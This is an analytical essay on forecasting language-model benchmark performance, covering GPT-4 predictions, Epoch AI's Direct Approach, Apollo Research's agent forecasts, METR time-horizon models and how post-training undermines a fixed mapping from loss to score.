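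An outsider's forecast shows how much of OpenAI's accuracy came from knowing its own plans. *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4* reviews this forecast, which was made a month before the release. It estimated GPT-4's compute, converted that to a loss of 1.87 and used a straight line to predict a score of 79.4% on MMLU. GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The retrospective reports a relative error of 8.1%, but a commenter replied that the forecast had implied about 50% more wrong answers than GPT-4 gave.

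The forecaster had assumed that GPT-4 would include no major advance in methods, and the miss doesn't show that this assumption was wrong. Epoch AI later estimated the model's training compute at 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about four times the forecaster's figure. On the Chinchilla curve, which has a floor of 1.69, that correction lowers the predicted loss from 1.87 to about 1.84. The straight line gives 86.4% at a loss of about 1.85, so the wrong compute figure is enough to explain the miss.

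The same estimate makes GPT-4's compute about 70 times GPT-3's. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag and 96.3% on ARC Challenge, two of the benchmarks in Finnveden's extrapolation, but only 87.5% on WinoGrande. Finnveden had said that near-maximum scores with 100 times the compute would be somewhat surprising. The forecast was too cautious for some tests, probably partly because of the better balance of parameters and data that Chinchilla introduced.

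Post-training hardly complicated these early forecasts. OpenAI found that GPT-4's base model and its post-trained version did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. A relation g from loss to benchmark score, fitted to base models, therefore still held for the post-trained model on such exams. It no longer held on harder tests once o1 appeared.

### Averages and single tasks

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) backtested the chain on many developers' models, covering 36 model sizes, 11 architectures and five orders of magnitude in compute. It used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its parameters and training tokens, fitted an S-curve from loss to score, and predicted the strongest models from the weaker ones. For overall scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, the average error was 6 points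 when extrapolating over a tenfold increase in compute. The OLMo ladder had average errors of about 4 points over a much longer extrapolation, but its task was easier because it only predicted models trained with its own recipe.

Individual tasks were harder to predict. More than half had errors below 10%, but some had much larger ones, especially tasks with multiple-choice scoring. The method also needed some models that had already begun to improve on a task.

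Average scores are easier to forecast partly because independent errors cancel. If a forecast misses each of 20 tasks by about 15 points in random directions, the error in their average is about 3.4 points. But if a new post-training method raises most of the scores together, the resulting errors do not cancel. A good record on averages is therefore weak evidence that forecasts will stay accurate when g shifts.

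### Forecasting agents without the loss

By 2025, forecasters wanted to predict how well AI agents would do on long tasks, but the leading companies disclosed neither compute nor loss for many of their models. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) compared six ways to make such predictions. Each starts from either training compute or release date, then either predicts the benchmark score directly or first predicts one of two general measures of ability and converts that into a score.

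One of these measures is the main component of scores across many benchmarks, similar to the one Ruan and colleagues used. The other is an Elo rating, based on people comparing two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of comparisons.

Better post-training affects the six methods differently. A direct forecast from compute misses it, because a newer model scores higher with the same compute. Predicting a general measure first doesn't help if that prediction still starts from compute, because it misses the improvement in the same way. A forecast from release date includes past improvements of every kind but assumes they will continue at the same pace.

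The researchers backtested all six routes on 38 models from a public leaderboard of open models. The route from date to Elo to benchmark was competitive with the others, and they chose it for their forecasts. But the leaderboard consists mostly of question-answering tests, so the backtest could not show how well the method works for agents that use tools over many steps.

They treated scaffolding as a choice between two curves for each benchmark. One was for general-purpose agents with little effort spent on getting the best out of the model ("low elicitation"), and the other for state-of-the-art agents. Their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software repairs, can now be compared with what happened:

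| Agent | Forecast for the start of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low elicitation | 54% | 76.8% |
| State of the art | 87% | 80.9% |

The first result comes from a February 2026 run described in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026). The run gave every model the same simple agent and instructions, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest. The second result is the best score at the end of 2025, as given in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Opus 4.5 had also set the 80.9% record, so it scored only about 4 points lower with the simple agent. The forecast gap between the two kinds of agent was 33 points.

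The two errors have opposite signs. If the Elo ratings had simply risen faster than predicted, both forecasts should have been too low, so the large error for simple agents probably comes from the second step, converting ratings to scores. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks may have taught models to do what elaborate scaffolds used to do for them, without raising their chat ratings to match. The February run also let most of the leading models reason at length. Apollo Research had warned that its method ignored gains from longer reasoning, and some of the researchers thought this made the estimates too conservative.

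The remaining gap still depends on the test conditions. According to the change log for Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, new scaffolding, new environments and higher token limits raised scores significantly in February 2026. An apparent change in models between two dates can therefore be partly due to a change in the test.

People forecasting by judgement did about as well as the state-of-the-art curve. In a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025, the median for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, also about 7 points too high. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, the median forecast was 1.1 and the actual score was 1.13. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that scores on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, rose faster than the combined forecast.

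Forecasts of rapid progress could also be wrong in 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* checks a scenario that expected 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year, when the best score was 74.5%. In 2026, progress was faster than several forecasts. By April, Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9%, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a model leaderboard. In September, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed 97% for Claude Opus 5 with a simple agent, about 20 points above the best simple-agent result in February. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher writes that software engineering forecasts made in mid-January seemed much too conservative by the following month.

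### From loss to a whole research paper

Longer-range forecasts need a way to connect today's measurements with work that no model can yet do. Epoch AI's 2023 forecast, the Direct Approach, estimates how much compute would be enough for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It derives g from what loss means instead of fitting it to benchmarks.

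Imagine an ideal judge who reads a text token by token to decide whether a human expert or a model wrote it. At each token, the judge compares how probable that token is for the expert and for the model. When the expert is the author, the logarithm of this ratio averages L − E, the reducible loss. The evidence adds up over the text, so the judge needs about

tokens = ln(required odds) ÷ (L − E)

To reach odds of 100 to 1 with a reducible loss of 0.1, the judge needs 4.6 ÷ 0.1 = 46 tokens. Epoch AI's median guess is that real judges need 53 times as many, or about 2,400 tokens here. The argument is that if nobody can tell a model's work from an expert's over the length of a scientific paper, the model can do that kind of work.

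Epoch AI puts a typical paper at about 5,600 tokens. With the same odds and the median slowdown, the reducible loss has to fall to 0.044. Reaching that loss takes about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP under the Chinchilla formula with the constants Epoch AI lists. The result is very sensitive to the slowdown factor, which Epoch AI estimated only from an internal poll. The poll's 15th percentile, a factor of 9.8, raises the required compute almost 60,000-fold.

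The full model draws these quantities from wide probability distributions and adds trends in spending, hardware and algorithms. Its estimate of algorithmic progress starts from a rate of about 2.5x a year in computer vision, adjusted for language models. Its default settings gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, with a median of 2029, though Epoch AI said this was not its overall view.

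The fixed mapping converts reducible loss into the length of work a model can do, and it applies to a base model imitating experts. A post-trained model can do a task well while writing in a style that any judge would recognise as a model's, so failing the imitation test doesn't show that it can't do the work. Epoch AI therefore calls its result a soft upper bound and lowers the compute requirement towards 10²⁵ FLOP on a logarithmic scale, so that 10³² FLOP, for example, becomes 10³⁰.

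That correction is made once and does not grow. If post-training keeps improving, models will need less and less pretraining to do the same work, and the forecast dates will be increasingly late. If the gains slow, the bound will loosen more slowly, and if they stop, the existing gap will stay the same. The forecast doesn't change in any of these cases because post-training is not one of its inputs.

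### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, instead forecast METR's time horizon, the length of a software task (measured by how long it takes a person) that an AI agent completes half the time. It had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They write

Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the multiplier from better methods, so A × C is effective compute. They assume that progress in A depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. Since both compute and the time horizon had grown at steady rates, they conclude that F is a power law and that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon. Their model excludes the possibility that AI researchers speed up progress without more compute.

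One check of the power law compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for each family's own level on each test. Correcting for unbalanced training raised this to 95%. The correction uses the Chinchilla formula to estimate each model's pretraining loss, then replaces the model's actual compute with the least compute that could reach that loss.

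On log scales, the slope of time horizon against effective compute was about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8. Using OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which growth slows around 2028, the model predicts a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than on the simple trend. The largest models fell slightly below the straight line, and allowing for such diminishing returns lengthens the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

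The fixed mapping here is F, because the model assumes that a gain in methods, whatever its source, has the same effect on the time horizon as an equal gain in compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods, including post-training, improved 3.5x a year (interval about 1.9x to 37x). For the time horizon to double every seven months, effective compute must then grow nearly 14x a year, which is 3.5x from methods multiplied by about 3.9x from training compute.

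Suppose that post-training supplied half of the progress in methods, measured in powers of ten, and that everything else continues as before. The formula gives:

| Post-training gains | Doubling time | Growth of the time horizon in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 7.0 months | 35x |
| Fall to half their rate | 8.0 months | 23x |
| Stop | 9.2 months | 15x |

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast can't represent the last two rows, because in their model progress in methods slows only when growth in experimental compute does. It also can't represent a sudden gain from post-training. The 40% acceleration in time horizons that Epoch AI dates to October 2024 would shorten the doubling time to five months. If compute kept growing at the same rate, methods would have to improve about 10x a year to produce that. Both families in the test came out before large-scale reasoning training spread, so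 their common slope doesn't show that F still held afterward.

### What the remedies give up

Forecasters can refit g whenever new models come out. This works for the next few months, but it loses most of the advance warning that made the chain attractive, because someone has to build and test a model with the new methods before the curve can include them. At first there may be only one such model, and pooling it with older ones can make g too steep, as in the earlier invented example.

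A forecaster who uses a capability index or an Elo rating as the middle step no longer needs the loss, and the measure already includes the effects of post-training. But the forecast is no longer tied directly to anything a developer decides before training, and the forecaster must also predict the index, usually from a trend over time. The relation between the index and a particular benchmark can also shift, as it probably did for simple agents on SWE-bench Verified.

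Adding a date term, as in Ivanov's regression, keeps loss in the formula and adds a yearly gain for everything else. The formula can still reflect a cap on pretraining or a sudden fall in loss, but it treats the passage of time as a cause. The yearly gain stays the same whether companies double their spending on reinforcement learning or stop it, and in a small sample it is hard to separate from the effect of loss.

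The most flexible remedy is to forecast post-training separately, using its own compute and its own curve. Shen and colleagues' formula for chess has this form. This remedy is also the most demanding, because companies seldom publish their reinforcement-learning compute, the ceilings of the curves are uncertain, and the gains vary greatly between tasks. A forecaster who gets the post-training term wrong may do worse than one who extended the overall trend.

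The table compares the remedies by their forecast errors, in points, in an invented example. An index has been rising by 13 points a year, 6 from falling loss and 7 from post-training. Several forecasters predict the index one year ahead, and all of them forecast the loss correctly.

| Forecast | Gains continue | Gains halve | Gains stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| g refitted today, then held fixed | 7 too low | 3.5 too low | Correct |
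| Date term, or trend in the index | Correct | 3.5 too high | 7 too high |
| Separate forecast that expects gains to halve | 3.5 too low | Correct | 3.5 too high |

Refitting every three months would reduce the largest error in the first row to about 1.8 points, but only for forecasts three months ahead. The separate forecast does best here only when its guess about post-training is right. Its practical advantage is that the guess is explicit, so a forecaster can revise it as soon as a company reports how much it is spending on reinforcement learning or how its latest run is levelling off.
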